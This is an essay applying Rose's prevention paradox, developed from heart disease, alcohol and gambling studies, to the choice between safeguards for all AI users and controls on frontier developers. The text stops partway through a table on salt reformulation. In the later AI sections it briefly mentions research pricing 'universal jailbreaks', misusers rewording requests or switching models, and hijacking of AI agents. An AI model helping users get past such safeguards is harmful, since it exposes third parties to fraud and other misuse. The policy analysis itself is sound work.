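# Safeguards for all AI users or controls on a few frontier developers: what the prevention paradox shows

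## Rose's argument for prevention aimed at everyone

The prevention paradox is an idea from epidemiology, the study of how disease varies across populations and why. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced it in a 1981 *British Medical Journal* article on heart disease, and made it part of a broader theory of prevention in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). The theory deals with a choice that comes up in most attempts to prevent harm, which is whether to find the few people most at risk and focus on them or to lower the risk slightly for everybody. People who want to prevent harm done with AI must similarly decide whether to focus on safeguards for the models that the public uses or on tight controls for the handful of organisations that build the most powerful ones. Rose's reasoning bears on that choice, though he developed it for heart attacks and high blood pressure,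 and some of it depends on features of those diseases.

### Why this person, and why this population

Rose encouraged his medical students to ask, "Why did this patient get this disease at this time?" Doctors ask this by instinct, and so do most researchers into the causes of disease when they compare people who fell ill with people who stayed well. He thought such comparisons could completely fail to explain why a whole population has so much of the disease. He therefore distinguished the causes of cases from the causes of incidence, the rate at which new cases appear.

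Rose's main example is the blood pressure of middle-aged men in two populations, Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. The spread within each group was proportionately about the same. In both groups, the differences between individuals were probably due mostly to genes, with a smaller contribution from surroundings and behaviour. But the whole London distribution was higher, and high blood pressure was common among the civil servants and absent among the nomads. Even a complete account of why individuals differ within each group would not explain this difference between the groups, because whatever raised the pressure in London raised it for practically everyone there.

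A cause that reaches everyone equally can't explain why one person falls ill and another doesn't. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, Rose wrote, the standard methods would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. He also suggested soft water as a possible real example. Everyone in Scotland drinks it, and within Scotland the softness of the local supply has no visible relation to deaths from heart and circulatory disease. Across the whole UK, where the water varies much more, softer water goes with higher death rates (a correlation of magnitude 0.67).

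The two questions also lead to different remedies. Marmot (2001), in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, imagines villages where dirty water makes children ill. A researcher comparing families within one village might find that children do better where the parents boil the water, and would recommend boiling. Another, comparing villages, would find less illness where the supply is clean and recommend building a clean supply. Both findings would be correct. Marmot also shows that a factor can be a poor guide to who will die and still be present in nearly every death. In a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer deaths, since most smokers never die of it, yet 95% of the deaths were among smokers.

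This reasoning applies to more than disease. *A Population Approach to Transportation Planning* applies the same distinction to roads, where the reasons a particular driver crashed differ from the reasons the United States has more than three million collisions a year.

### The high-risk strategy and the population strategy

Each question has its own prevention strategy. A high-risk strategy means finding the people most at risk and acting only on them, as when doctors screen for high blood pressure and prescribe tablets to those who have it. A population strategy means lowering everyone's risk by changing a cause that affects them all, such as the amount of salt in a country's food.

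Rose acknowledged the advantages of the high-risk strategy. The treatment suits the person who gets it, and that person has a reason to cooperate. Doctors are more comfortable intervening when they have a special justification. Limited money and time go where the need is greatest, and any side effects are more acceptable because the expected benefit is large. In one of his own trials, he and his colleagues screened some 20,000 London civil servants, picked out about 1,500 smokers with other signs of high risk, and counselled a random half to stop. The results were excellent, and he attributed this to the men knowing that they had a special reason to quit.

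Rose weighed this against the cost of screening, which doctors have to repeat as people's readings change, and which tends to attract the people who need it least. The strategy also leaves the underlying cause in place, so doctors have to find and treat new people in every generation. And patients have to eat, drink or smoke differently from their friends, which few people manage for long.

Rose's most serious complaint was that doctors are bad at predicting who will fall ill. In the UK Heart Disease Prevention Project, 2% of the men had both the usual risk factors and signs of ischaemia, a restricted blood supply to the heart. Over five years, 22% of them had a heart attack, against 4% of all the men in the study. It would be hard to find a better high-risk group, yet most of its members had no heart attack in that time, and 88% of the heart attacks happened to other men.

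Rose claimed three advantages for the population strategy. First, it is radical, meaning that it removes the cause. Second, it has large potential. He calculated from the Framingham Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would cut the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%. Third, it works with social norms, because once not smoking is normal, individuals no longer need persuading. Its drawbacks are the reverse of the high-risk strategy's strengths. Most people would have been all right anyway, so each gains little and has little reason to take part. Doctors also lose motivation, as many did when only 5 or 10% of the patients they advised to stop smoking quit. Because the benefit to each person is small, even rare side effects can cancel it out.

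These drawbacks help to explain why the high-risk strategy is usually more popular. Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026), in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, describe an "individualising pull" of money and political attention towards work with high-risk individuals, because its effects are visible and easy to attribute. Even experts can favour targeting high-risk individuals. Stephen John, in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, recalls an epidemiologist who gave a stirring talk in favour of population strategies and afterwards complained that the police had fined a friend for driving "just over 80" on the motorway instead of going after boy racers. John doesn't put this down to simple irrationality, because he thinks people have good ethical reasons both to help those in the greatest danger and to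 improve the health of the whole population, and sometimes they can't do both.

### Where the cases come from

The case for the population strategy rests partly on arithmetic. Rose illustrated this arithmetic with data on Down's syndrome, which is much more common among the babies of older mothers.

| Mother's age | Share of all births | Risk per 1,000 births | Share of Down's syndrome cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
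| Under 30 | 78% | 0.7 | 51% |
| 30–34 | 16% | 1.3 | 20% |
| 35–39 | 5% | 3.7 | 16% |
| 40–44 | 0.95% | 13.1 | 11% |
| 45 and over | 0.05% | 34.6 | 2% |

To see where the last column comes from, take 100,000 births. Mothers under 30 account for 78,000 of them, and a risk of 0.7 per 1,000 produces about 55 cases. Mothers aged 40 and over account for 1,000 births, and their average risk of about 14 per 1,000 produces 14 cases. The relative risk, meaning how many times likelier the harm is in one group than in another, is therefore about 20 for the older mothers compared with the younger. But there are 78 births to younger mothers for every birth to an older one, which more than makes up for it. (The original table also gives an overall rate of 1.5 per 1,000. The rows imply about 1.1, but the shares come out right.)

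A screening programme confined to mothers of 40 and over would cover 1% of births and could find at most 13% of cases. Rose concluded that many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few people at high risk. He thought that relative risk may be the best measure of how strongly a cause acts on the people exposed to it, but that it does not show how much disease the cause produces in a population.

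Rose wrote only that many people at low risk "may" produce more cases than a few people at high risk, and that this seems to be common. Whether it happens depends on how many people are at each level of risk and how steeply the risk rises. The table shows that half the cases occur among younger mothers, but not how to lower the risk for all of them. If most cases come from low-risk people, that is a reason to look for a population strategy, but someone still has to find one that works.

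### Two meanings of "prevention paradox"

Rose used the name "prevention paradox" for the main drawback of the population strategy, not for the Down's syndrome result. The drawback is that a measure that greatly benefits a population "offers little to each participating individual". His examples included immunisation and seat belts. A great many people have to wear a seat belt for each life saved, and nearly all of them would have been fine without it.

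Other writers soon used the name for a point about where cases come from. Kreitman (1986), in *Alcohol Consumption and the Preventive Paradox*, applied it to the finding that people who drink more than the recommended limits run a high risk of harm but make up only a minority of alcohol casualties. He also compared the two kinds of remedy and found that getting everyone to keep within the usual limits would do about as much good as everyone cutting their drinking to about 70% of its current level. This later sense is now very common. When Walsh, Wallace and colleagues report in *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high-risk screening program?* that "Rose's prevention paradox" applies to dementia, they mean that most cases over 29 years arose among people at normal risk. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* wrongly credits Rose with coining the term in this sense, though he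 did make the observation in his 1985 paper.

Some writers stretch the later sense further. Spurling and Vinson (2005), in *Alcohol-Related Injuries*, questioned 2,517 injured patients in Missouri emergency departments and estimated that drinking in the previous six hours had caused 10.6% of the injuries. Amounts that most guidelines treat as safe accounted for 43% of those alcohol-related injuries. Spurling and Vinson present this surprisingly large share as evidence for the prevention paradox, although it is less than half.

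The World Health Organization's *World Health Report 2002* separates the two ideas in a passage that the course site NextGenU reproduces. It calls the idea that most cases come from the many people at lower risk an "axiom" of preventive medicine, and it uses "prevention paradox" for the small benefit to each participant. In the report's example for the axiom, the 9% of people with three or more risk factors for melanoma, a skin cancer, have only 24% of the cases.

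Rose's paradox can be true without the statement about where cases come from, which this report calls "the majority claim", and the reverse also holds. If everyone in a population ran the same small risk, a protective measure would offer little to each person, which is Rose's paradox, but there would be no high-risk minority to compare with the rest. The Down's syndrome table is the opposite case. Most births are at low risk and half the cases are among the youngest mothers, but there is no measure to offer. The majority claim is a matter of fact, while Rose's paradox leads to a moral question. Thompson (2016), who doubts that it is a paradox in the philosophers' sense, puts that question as whether to adopt a measure when the typical person can't expect to gain from it.

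### Which strategy has priority

Rose expected many diseases to need both strategies for a long time, and saw little competition between them. But he called the high-risk strategy "an interim expedient" for protecting susceptible people while the causes of incidence remained unknown or beyond anyone's control. He thought discovering and controlling those causes should always come first, because if health authorities can remove a cause, it no longer matters who was susceptible to it. This ranking depends both on the majority claim and on there being a common cause that somebody can remove. Contaminated water and cigarettes fit that description better than a mother's age does.

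Rose's distinction between the many people at small risk and the few at high risk has a parallel in AI. A general model is an AI model that a developer sells or releases for many purposes, such as the models behind ChatGPT and the other large chatbots. The public uses these models for everything from homework to medical questions, but only a few organisations, known as frontier developers, train the most capable ones. Many models run on the developer's own computers, where the developer can refuse requests and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves) and then run or alter it. A population strategy for AI would build safeguards into general models, so that the risk falls a little for every user. Tight controls on frontier developers look more like a high-risk strategy, although they target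 companies rather than patients. This is an analogy, and little published work has applied it to the misuse of AI; Dockweiler and colleagues apply Rose to AI systems that give health advice, which is a different problem. The analogy is weakest where harms differ in size. Each case of Down's syndrome counts once in Rose's table, whatever the mother's age, whereas one person's misuse of AI might produce an embarrassing fake photograph and another's might kill thousands of people.

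## When most cases come from the low-risk majority

The majority claim, that most cases come from the many people at low or moderate risk, is true in some populations and false in others, and a line of algebra is enough to tell which. Suppose that a fraction p of a population belongs to a high-risk group, and that the group's relative risk, compared with everyone else, is R. Call the number of people N and the risk outside the group r. The group then produces pN × Rr cases, and everyone else produces (1 − p)N × r. Dividing the group's cases by the total makes N and r cancel, which leaves:

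share of cases from the high-risk group = pR / (pR + 1 − p)

The group's share of cases passes one half when the relative risk R is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is the number of people outside the group for each person inside it. This threshold doesn't depend on how common the harm is overall.

In Rose's Down's syndrome data, mothers aged 40 and over have about 15 times the average risk of mothers under 40. They make up about 1% of mothers (p), so the formula gives 0.15/1.14, or about 13%, which matches their share of the cases. To produce half the cases, they would need more than 99 times the risk. The men in Rose's best high-risk group for heart attacks made up 2% of the sample and had about six times the risk of the rest, well short of the 49 times needed to produce half the cases.

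The smaller the high-risk group, the higher its relative risk must be for it to produce most cases. The relative risk must be above 9 if the group is one person in ten, and above 999 if it is one in a thousand. Few risk factors for disease come near that, so when doctors single out a very small group, most cases will almost certainly come from outside it, and finding that they do tells us little.

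But the formula doesn't limit R. If people outside the group have no risk, R is infinite and every case occurs in the group, however small the group is. For example, only parachutists die while parachuting. AI misuse may include similar harms, which few people are both able and willing to cause with a model. For those harms, a relative risk of 999 is not obviously implausible.

### How steeply risk rises

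Splitting people into two groups is a simplification, since most exposures come in degrees. The risk function is the curve that gives the risk at each level of exposure. Multiplying the risk at each level by the number of people at that level gives the harm density, which shows how much of the total harm comes from each level. The table uses an invented population of 1,000 people, of whom 900 have an exposure of 1 unit, 90 have 5 units and 10 have 20 units. It gives each group's share of the harm under three risk functions.

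| How risk rises | 900 people at 1 unit | 90 people at 5 units | 10 people at 20 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to exposure | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| With the square of exposure | 13% | 31% | 56% |
| No risk below 10 units | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The people are the same in every row, and only the risk curve changes. The Norwegian alcohol researcher Ole-Jørgen Skog worked out the general result in 1999. Sherk, Churchill and colleagues summarise it in *Distributions of alcohol use and alcohol-caused death and disability in Canada* (2024), writing that the claim that most cases come from the low-risk majority fails only where the risk curve bends steeply upwards. A sharp threshold, as in the bottom row, is the extreme case. Skog expected a nearly straight line for accidents and violence, which tend to follow from single bouts of drunkenness.

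If risk is proportional to exposure, each group's share of the harm equals its share of the exposure. The majority claim then depends on how concentrated the exposure is. Among Canadian men, the tenth who drink most consume 45.9% of the alcohol and account for 44.7% of the deaths it causes, about what we would expect if risk were nearly proportional to consumption. In the United States, the top tenth of drinkers consume 55–61% of the alcohol, according to figures that Sherk and colleagues cite. If the same risk function applied there, most of the deaths would be in the top tenth, and the majority claim would be false.

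Gambling can be even more concentrated. *Gambling consumption and harm* (Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow, 2023) describes a study in which 4.2% of gamblers accounted for half of all spending, and another in which people with gambling problems provided over 70% of the revenue from online casino games.

Rossow, Bogstrand and colleagues (2013), in *Associations between heavy episodic drinking and alcohol related injuries*, tested Skog's expectation on injuries serious enough to need a hospital. They took patients at a large Oslo emergency department who had alcohol in their blood, or who reported drinking in the six hours before the injury, and compared how often they got drunk with how often drinkers in a national survey did. The risk of injury rose almost linearly with the frequency of drunkenness. People who got drunk several times a month or more made up 6.6% of drinkers and had 41.6% of the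 alcohol-related injuries. Those shares imply a relative risk of about 10, below the 14 that the formula requires for this group to account for half the injuries. For injuries from violence, the group's share was 48%, which implies a relative risk of about 13, so the other drinkers still had a slight majority of the injuries.

Researchers don't always agree on the shape of the risk curve, partly because they plot it differently. Kesaite and colleagues found seven studies of risk curves in gambling published since 2010. Five reported mostly exponential curves, on which risk stays low for a while and then climbs steeply. But some of this work treated ordered categories as equally spaced, which can make a straight line look curved. Suppose three groups of gamblers lose $10, $100 and $1,000 a month, and their risk is proportional to their losses. A chart that spaces the groups evenly will show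 a steepening curve. The two studies that used continuous or rescaled measures found lines that were straight, or that rose early and then levelled off. A line that levels off supports the majority claim even more than a straight one does.

### Alcohol deaths in Canada

Sherk and colleagues used harm density to find out which Canadian drinkers suffer most of the harm from alcohol. They combined sales figures and survey data on drinking with published estimates of how the risk of each disease or injury rises with intake, and modelled the lifetime risk of an alcohol-caused death at each level of drinking, one gram of pure alcohol a day at a time. Harm density peaked at 25 grams a day for men, which is a little under two Canadian standard drinks, and at 13 grams for women, a little under one. (The men's peak falls at a point where the curve for strokes jumps because of how earlier studies had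 grouped drinkers, so its exact position may not mean much.)

The usual test in alcohol research compares the top tenth of drinkers with the other nine tenths. Sherk and colleagues found that in Canada, the lowest-drinking 90% had 55.3% of the alcohol-caused deaths among men and 53.1% among women. (The paper's abstract gives 46.9% for women, but that is the top tenth's share.) They also counted years of healthy life lost, which combines early death with disability. On that measure, the lowest-drinking 90% had 53.7% of the harm among women but only 49.8% among men. So for Canadian men, the claim that most harm comes from the lower-drinking majority is true of deaths but narrowly false of healthy years lost.

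Most of the deaths among these nine tenths came from the heavier drinkers in the group. Nearly half of all the deaths were among people between the midpoint and the top tenth, who drank about 12 to 53 grams a day if they were men and about 7 to 26 if they were women. The lighter-drinking half of all drinkers had only 8.7% of the deaths among men and 5.2% among women. The majority claim would be far from true without the people in between, who are numerous and at moderate risk.

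The model behind these estimates assumes that each person's drinking stays constant throughout adult life. It also leaves out harm to other people, such as the victims of drunk drivers.

### Where to draw the line

A margin of a few percentage points depends heavily on which group is treated as high-risk. In *Drinking patterns and the distribution of alcohol-related harms in Ireland* (2019), O'Dwyer, Mongan and colleagues used a 2013 national survey in which drinkers reported whether their own drinking had caused any of eight harms in the past year, including fights, accidents, being stopped by the police, and harm to their finances, health, work or home life. They sorted 4,338 drinkers by whether they were dependent on alcohol and, if not, by how often they had a heavy session, meaning at least 60 grams of alcohol (six Irish standard drinks).

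| Type of drinker | Share of drinkers | Share of harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependent on alcohol | 6.9% | 27.4% |
| Heavy session at least monthly | 31.5% | 34.7% |
| Heavy session 1–11 times a year | 30.6% | 24.0% |
| No heavy sessions | 31.0% | 13.9% |

O'Dwyer and colleagues treated dependent drinkers as the high-risk group. Because the other drinkers had 72.6% of the harms, the researchers concluded that the prevention paradox, in its later sense, applies in Ireland. The conclusion reverses if the high-risk group also includes people who have a heavy session every month, because the group then makes up 38.4% of drinkers and has 62.1% of the harms. The drinkers whom O'Dwyer and colleagues call low-risk, those with no heavy sessions, have less than half their proportionate share of the harms.

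The Norwegian injury result reverses just as easily when the cut-off moves. Adding the people who get drunk about once a month enlarges the high-risk group from 6.6% to 11.9% of drinkers and raises its share of the injuries from 41.6% to 54.7%. In Canada, the top fifth of male drinkers accounted for 64.3% of the deaths. Some cut-off will always put most cases in the high-risk group, because a group that is widened far enough will include more than half of them.

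Published results vary accordingly. Sherk and colleagues cite an earlier Canadian study in which the 12% of people who drank more than the national guidelines recommended accounted for 62% of alcohol-caused deaths, and a Swiss study in which people who drank less than the guideline amounts had 87% of the problems. The two studies used different cut-offs and counted different harms, and the kind of harm can change the result by itself. Dependent drinkers had about a quarter of the harms in Ireland, but in an American study that O'Dwyer and colleagues mention, they were about 10% of the sample and accounted for 57% of drink-driving incidents.

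A cut-off is still easier to defend if researchers fix it before they see the results and draw it around a group that somebody could find and treat. Irish doctors could conceivably offer treatment to the 6.9% of drinkers who are dependent, but a programme for 38.4% of drinkers would hardly be a high-risk strategy. On those grounds, O'Dwyer and colleagues chose a reasonable cut-off, even though a different one would have given the opposite answer. People with a stake in the result also have reasons to prefer one cut-off to another. O'Dwyer and colleagues note that alcohol industry lobbyists often argue that policy should deal only with high-risk drinkers.

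### Risky people and risky occasions

In *Unravelling the preventive paradox for acute alcohol problems*, Stockwell, Hawks and colleagues (1996) made a different objection, that researchers had been sorting drinkers by the wrong quantity. Someone who drinks six pints on Saturday and nothing the rest of the week has a moderate average intake, so a survey that records averages will attribute an injury that night to a moderate drinker. Stockwell and colleagues reanalysed the data in which Kreitman had found most alcohol harm among moderate drinkers, and added an Australian survey. When they sorted people by how much they drank on the heaviest of the last four days, or on the day the harm occurred, the paradox disappeared. According to *Alcohol-Related Injuries*, of the 67 people in the Australian survey who reported harm from intoxication, only 25% were hazardous drinkers by average intake,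 but 87% had drunk a hazardous amount that day.

Skog suggested a "second-order" paradox behind the original one, in which moderate drinkers also account for most episodes of drunkenness because there are so many of them. Gmel, Klingemann and colleagues (2001) found this pattern when they sorted Swiss drinkers by both average intake and binge drinking. *Re: Gmel et al*, a commentary on their paper, accepts the finding but argues that it is hardly paradoxical, given how common occasional bingeing is.

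Both sides can be right, because most of the harm comes from people whose average intake is unremarkable, at times when they are drinking a lot. Advice to keep one's weekly average down would therefore do little for someone who drinks heavily only on Saturdays, whereas measures against drunkenness might do a good deal. Prevention would still have to reach many people, because over two thirds of Irish drinkers either were dependent or had at least one heavy session a year. The commentary on the Swiss study argues that the paradox "vanishes" when researchers sort people by bingeing, but still concludes that bingeing is common enough to justify prevention aimed at the general population.

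Stockwell's figures may also overstate the case. *Alcohol-Related Injuries* points out that the Australian survey asked about problems of intoxication, so it probably missed injuries that followed two or three drinks. The Missouri study covered injuries whatever their cause. Drinking accounted for 18.2% of major injuries, and supposedly safe amounts accounted for 9.9%, a little over half of that. For minor injuries, the figures were 7.6% and 2.5%. These estimates came from comparing patients' drinking with their own drinking a day earlier. When the researchers instead compared the patients with other local residents, the low amounts accounted for about half of the major injuries caused by drinking. These are subgroup results from the hospitals of one county, but they suggest that classifying injuries by how much people drank on the occasion does not always attribute most of the harm to heavy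 drinking.

### Counting mild and severe harms alike

All of these shares depend on what a study counts as one harm. Gambling researchers have argued about this at length since Australian studies reported that low-risk gamblers as a group bore more of the harm than problem gamblers did. Delfabbro and King (2017), in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, objected that yes-or-no questions understate how often the heaviest gamblers come to harm, because someone who once couldn't pay the rent scores the same as someone who can't pay it most months. They also thought the definitions of harm were too broad. Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2022) add that many of the items low-risk gamblers most often tick seem to describe time or money spent on gambling instead of something else, a standard by which a trip to the cinema would also count as harmful.

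The Irish alcohol survey has a milder version of the scoring problem. It gave one point for a harm that happened once and two points for a harm that happened more than once, even fifty times. O'Dwyer and colleagues accept that this undercounts harm but consider it good enough for comparing groups. It probably does affect the comparison, though. Repeated harm to finances affected 45.8% of dependent drinkers and 1.9% of low-risk drinkers, so the two-point cap lowers the dependent drinkers' share.

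Browne and Rockloff (2017), in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling*, replied that harm is a matter of degree and that researchers should measure how severe it is instead of arguing over which harms are real. In the method they favour, experts, gamblers and members of the public judge how much, if at all, a set of problems lowers a person's quality of life. Researchers then add up the losses across the population. Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement*, report results from using this method in the Australian state of Victoria. On a scale where 1 is perfect health and 0 is a life not worth living, problem gamblers lost 0.44, moderate-risk gamblers 0.29 and low-risk gamblers 0.13.

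On those weights, one problem gambler suffers as much as about three and a half low-risk gamblers, so the low-risk group bears more of the total harm wherever it outnumbers problem gamblers by more than that ratio. Weighing by severity can therefore support the majority claim, if the weights are right. A loss of 0.13 seems high for people who usually report only having less to spend. Browne and Rockloff concede that question framing and the stigma attached to gambling may push up ratings at the mild end, though they think the bias would have to be very large to change their conclusion. Even a modest error in the low-risk weight has a large effect on the total, because it applies to the largest group.

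*Harm-to-self from gambling*, a national survey of Australian adults, found that 14.7% of gamblers reported some harm, including 1.9% who reported a high level of it. That makes nearly seven people with lower-level harm for each person with high-level harm. Which group bears most of the total harm depends on how much worse high-level harm is, and these percentages don't measure that. The people with lower-level harm bear most of the total unless high-level harm is more than about seven times as bad.

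Some studies look at different kinds of harm separately instead of weighting them. In *The prevention paradox applies to some but not all gambling harms*, Browne, Volberg and colleagues (2020) asked 3,795 people in Finland who gambled at least monthly about 72 possible harms. Most of the financial, emotional and work-related harms fell on people without severe gambling problems. Most of the harms involving health, relationships, and crime or other deviant behaviour fell on people with severe problems, as did the most serious harms on the list, such as unsafe living conditions.

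Volberg, Zorn and colleagues (2021), in *Gambling Harm and the Prevention Paradox in Massachusetts*, repeated the analysis with a shorter list, limited to significant harms. The less severe groups still accounted for most of every kind of harm, and for 72.9% of the total. But the most severe group made up at least 90% of the gamblers with nine or more harms, compared with less than a third of those with one, two or three.

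A systematic review, *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?*, found the same pattern across the better studies and suggested scoring people on the severity of their harms as well as the number. Britain's Gambling Commission now uses a weaker version of the later sense, in which a "substantial proportion" of the harm arises among people who are not at high risk. This is easier to defend than a claim about the majority of harm, but it could be true even if most of the harm came from the high-risk group.

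### When to expect a low-risk majority

Browne, Rawat and colleagues, who did much of the research supporting a wide view of gambling harm, think the majority claim best suits a single outcome that either happens or doesn't, and people who clearly do or don't belong to the risk group. Down's syndrome fits that description, unlike gambling harm. The alcohol and gambling studies, together with the formula, suggest four of the five conditions below. The remaining condition, independence, rarely comes up when researchers count harm to the drinker or the gambler, but it matters when one person's act can injure many others.

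1. The risk function is smooth and not too steep. A straight line or one that levels off will do, unless a few people account for most of the exposure. A sharp threshold puts all the harm above it.

2. The relative risk is moderate for the size of the high-risk group, which means below (1 − p)/p. A relative risk of 50 is moderate for one person in a thousand and enormous for one in ten.

3. Cases are of similar severity. If an average case from the high-risk group does k times as much harm as an average case from outside it, kR has to replace R in the formula. One person in a thousand with a relative risk of only 10 would then account for most of the harm if each of their cases were 100 times as bad. Where losses are heavy-tailed, so that a few extreme events make up much of the total, k may also be very hard to estimate.

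4. Cases occur independently. Average numbers of cases add up whether they do or not, but in a large population independent cases also keep the actual total close to the average, and preventing one of them leaves the others as they were. If a single act causes thousands of cases, or gives other people the means to cause more, the total can swing widely from year to year, and sorting the victims by their own level of risk won't reveal where the harm began.

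5. The cut-off is defensible. Researchers should choose it before they know the answer, and it should mark off people whom somebody could identify in advance and do something about.

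## Who is "high-risk" in AI: users, models or developers

Each of these conditions assumes a population and a high-risk group inside it. In Rose's examples both are easy to identify, because the man with high blood pressure is also the one who may have the heart attack and the one the doctor treats. With AI, one person may type the request, another may be harmed, and the only party able to prevent the harm may be a company that knows neither of them. Rose's scheme can therefore be applied to AI in more than one way, depending on whether the population consists of users, models or developers.

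| Population | Majority | High-risk minority | Matching control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Ordinary users of general models | People who intend serious harm, above all capable actors | Identity checks, monitoring, closing accounts |
| Models | Models that add little to what people can already do | Models with dangerous abilities or weak safeguards | Testing before release, and limited release or none |
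| Developers | The many companies with less capable models | The few frontier developers | Security rules, audits and reporting duties for those companies |

This classification is an extrapolation from Rose and doesn't come from the literature on AI. Users are the closest match, since they are people and differ in how likely they are to cause harm. But what a user can do also depends on the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe, writes this as

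effective capability = f(user's own capability, AI's capability, X)

where X is whatever else the user has access to, such as tools and information. The function f is only schematic, with no numbers behind it. Uplift is the difference between the effective capability and what the user could do alone. An expert may get little uplift from a model that would help a novice a great deal, and a novice may be unable to act on advice that an expert could use. The likelihood of misuse has the same mixed origin. It depends on people's skills, resources and intentions as well as on the model, as Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, point out. A ranking of models by capability therefore leaves out part of the risk, and so does a ranking of users.

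Customers, not developers' staff, do most of the harm, so the company with the most users may well have the most misuse on its systems even if its safeguards are the best, much as the largest brewery probably supplies the most drunk drivers. A developer's share of cases is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous its models are.

### Harming others, and getting round prevention

The prevention paradox, in Rose's sense, applies even more strongly to AI misuse than to seat belts. Someone who wears a seat belt has a small chance of needing it, but a safeguard against misuse usually benefits the user even less, because misuse mostly harms other people. A fraudster only loses from it. An honest user benefits from the filters on other people's accounts, not from the one on her own, and she loses out whenever the model refuses a legitimate request. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From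 AI Misuse*, call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". Their example is a rule against any output about violence, which would also stop people from using the model to analyse violent fiction.

Users therefore have no health motive to accept a safeguard, so developers or governments have to impose it. Rose hoped that new social norms would eventually make persuasion unnecessary. That might happen with careless users but is hard to imagine with extortionists. But Thompson's moral question becomes easier, because most people would more readily accept a measure that does little for them if it protects others, as a ban on drunk driving does.

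People who misuse AI also react to prevention. Heart disease doesn't adapt when bakers take salt out of bread, but a criminal whom one model refuses can reword the request, open another account or try another model. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safeguards. Some defences were hard to break, while others failed quickly and cheaply. FAR.AI concluded that terrorists and others whom one model stops could look for another.

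Rose could use the Framingham data to estimate the effect of lower blood pressure because the relation between blood pressure and death doesn't change when doctors act on it. With AI misuse, a safeguard can change the relation between the risk factor and harm, because people may switch to another model. Its benefit therefore depends partly on the least protected model of similar ability that a determined person can find. Switching takes time and some skill, so safeguards should deter casual offenders much more than determined ones.

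Goldstein and Sastry note that observed misuse is a skewed sample, because malicious users try to hide what they do. If the most skilled users are the best at hiding, counts of detected cases will understate the share that comes from capable actors.

### Deliberate harm has a threshold in intent

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) divides the harms of AI into intentional and unintentional ones. Its example of an unintentional harm is a model that gives false medical advice to someone who relies on it. For Rose's argument it helps to divide the unintentional harms again, by who suffers:

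- Deliberate harm is harm that a user means to do to others, such as fraud.
- Careless harm is harm that a user does to others without meaning to, for example by giving a relative a dose of medicine that a chatbot suggested and nobody checked.
- Harm to the user falls on the person who uses the model, as in the example of false medical advice.

Deliberate harm requires someone willing to do it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes misuse as a case where the user supplies the harmful objective and the AI changes what that user can accomplish. Most users have no such objective, and a better model doesn't give them one. Someone with no wish to defraud anyone has practically no risk of committing fraud with a chatbot, whereas a mother under 30 still has a small risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. On Skog's analysis, the majority claim fails when risk has a sharp threshold like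 this. The low-risk majority contribute almost none of the deliberate harm, however numerous they are.

The group above the threshold may still be large. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls it plausible, "if not overwhelmingly likely", that some users of any such system will have nefarious purposes. If one user in 10,000 did, that would be 100,000 out of a billion.

The line between high-risk users and everyone else is also a little unclear. Intent depends partly on how easy the act is, and someone who would never spend a weekend learning to fake a photograph may do it if it takes ten seconds. Some harm will also come from innocent people's accounts. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that malicious actors may hijack other people's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

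Intent matters, but nobody can measure it as doctors measure blood pressure, and people with bad intentions conceal them. A developer may therefore have to put a safeguard on every account to stop a few people, just as airports scan every passenger. The benefit of such a safeguard comes from stopping those few, whereas Rose's population strategy lowers a great many small risks. Applying a safeguard to all users therefore isn't evidence that ordinary users cause most of the harm.

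Careless harm and harm to the user don't require intent. Anyone can fail to check an answer, and the risk of harm presumably rises with how often people use a model and how much they trust it, and depends on what they use it for. These harms can follow Rose's pattern, with most cases among ordinary users, provided that risk doesn't rise too steeply with exposure, but it may. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying exposure to AI as epidemiologists study exposure to air pollution, and suggests that moderate use may benefit people and extreme use may harm them. If so, a fairly small number of very heavy users could account for most of the harm to users.

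### How a rule for a few companies reaches everyone

Safeguards for all users and controls on a few developers can be the same measure, because "all users" describes the people it affects and "a few developers" describes the companies that have to carry it out. If a government requires the largest developers to make their chatbots refuse to help with fraud, it is controlling a handful of companies and also changing a product for everyone who uses it. Leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users by February 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and the number of people using AI has since passed a billion. Parikh and colleagues observe that a single update to a model can alter the exposure of millions of people wherever they live.

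Governments have tried the same approach with salt. About three quarters of the salt Australians eat comes from processed and packaged food, according to *An Evaluation of the Effects of the Australian Food and Health Dialogue*, and the proportion is similar in other developed countries. Manufacturers' recipes therefore largely determine how much salt people eat. The British government began a salt reduction programme in 2003, and its food regulator later published targets for 85 types of food. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* reports that the salt in breakfast cereals fell by 57% between 2004 and 2011. Average salt intake in England fell from 9.5 grams a day in 2003 to 8.1 grams in 2011, according to figures cited in *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* (Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues, 2026).

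The programme also tried to persuade people to eat less salt, so the improvement could have come from new recipes or new habits. *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior* (Gressier, Sassi and Frost, 2021) compared food diaries from national surveys in 2008/09 and 2016/17. Over that time, the sodium in what people ate and drank fell by 17%, from 94.8 to 78.7 milligrams per 100 grams.

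| Source of the change | Sodium, mg per 100 g |
| --- | --- |
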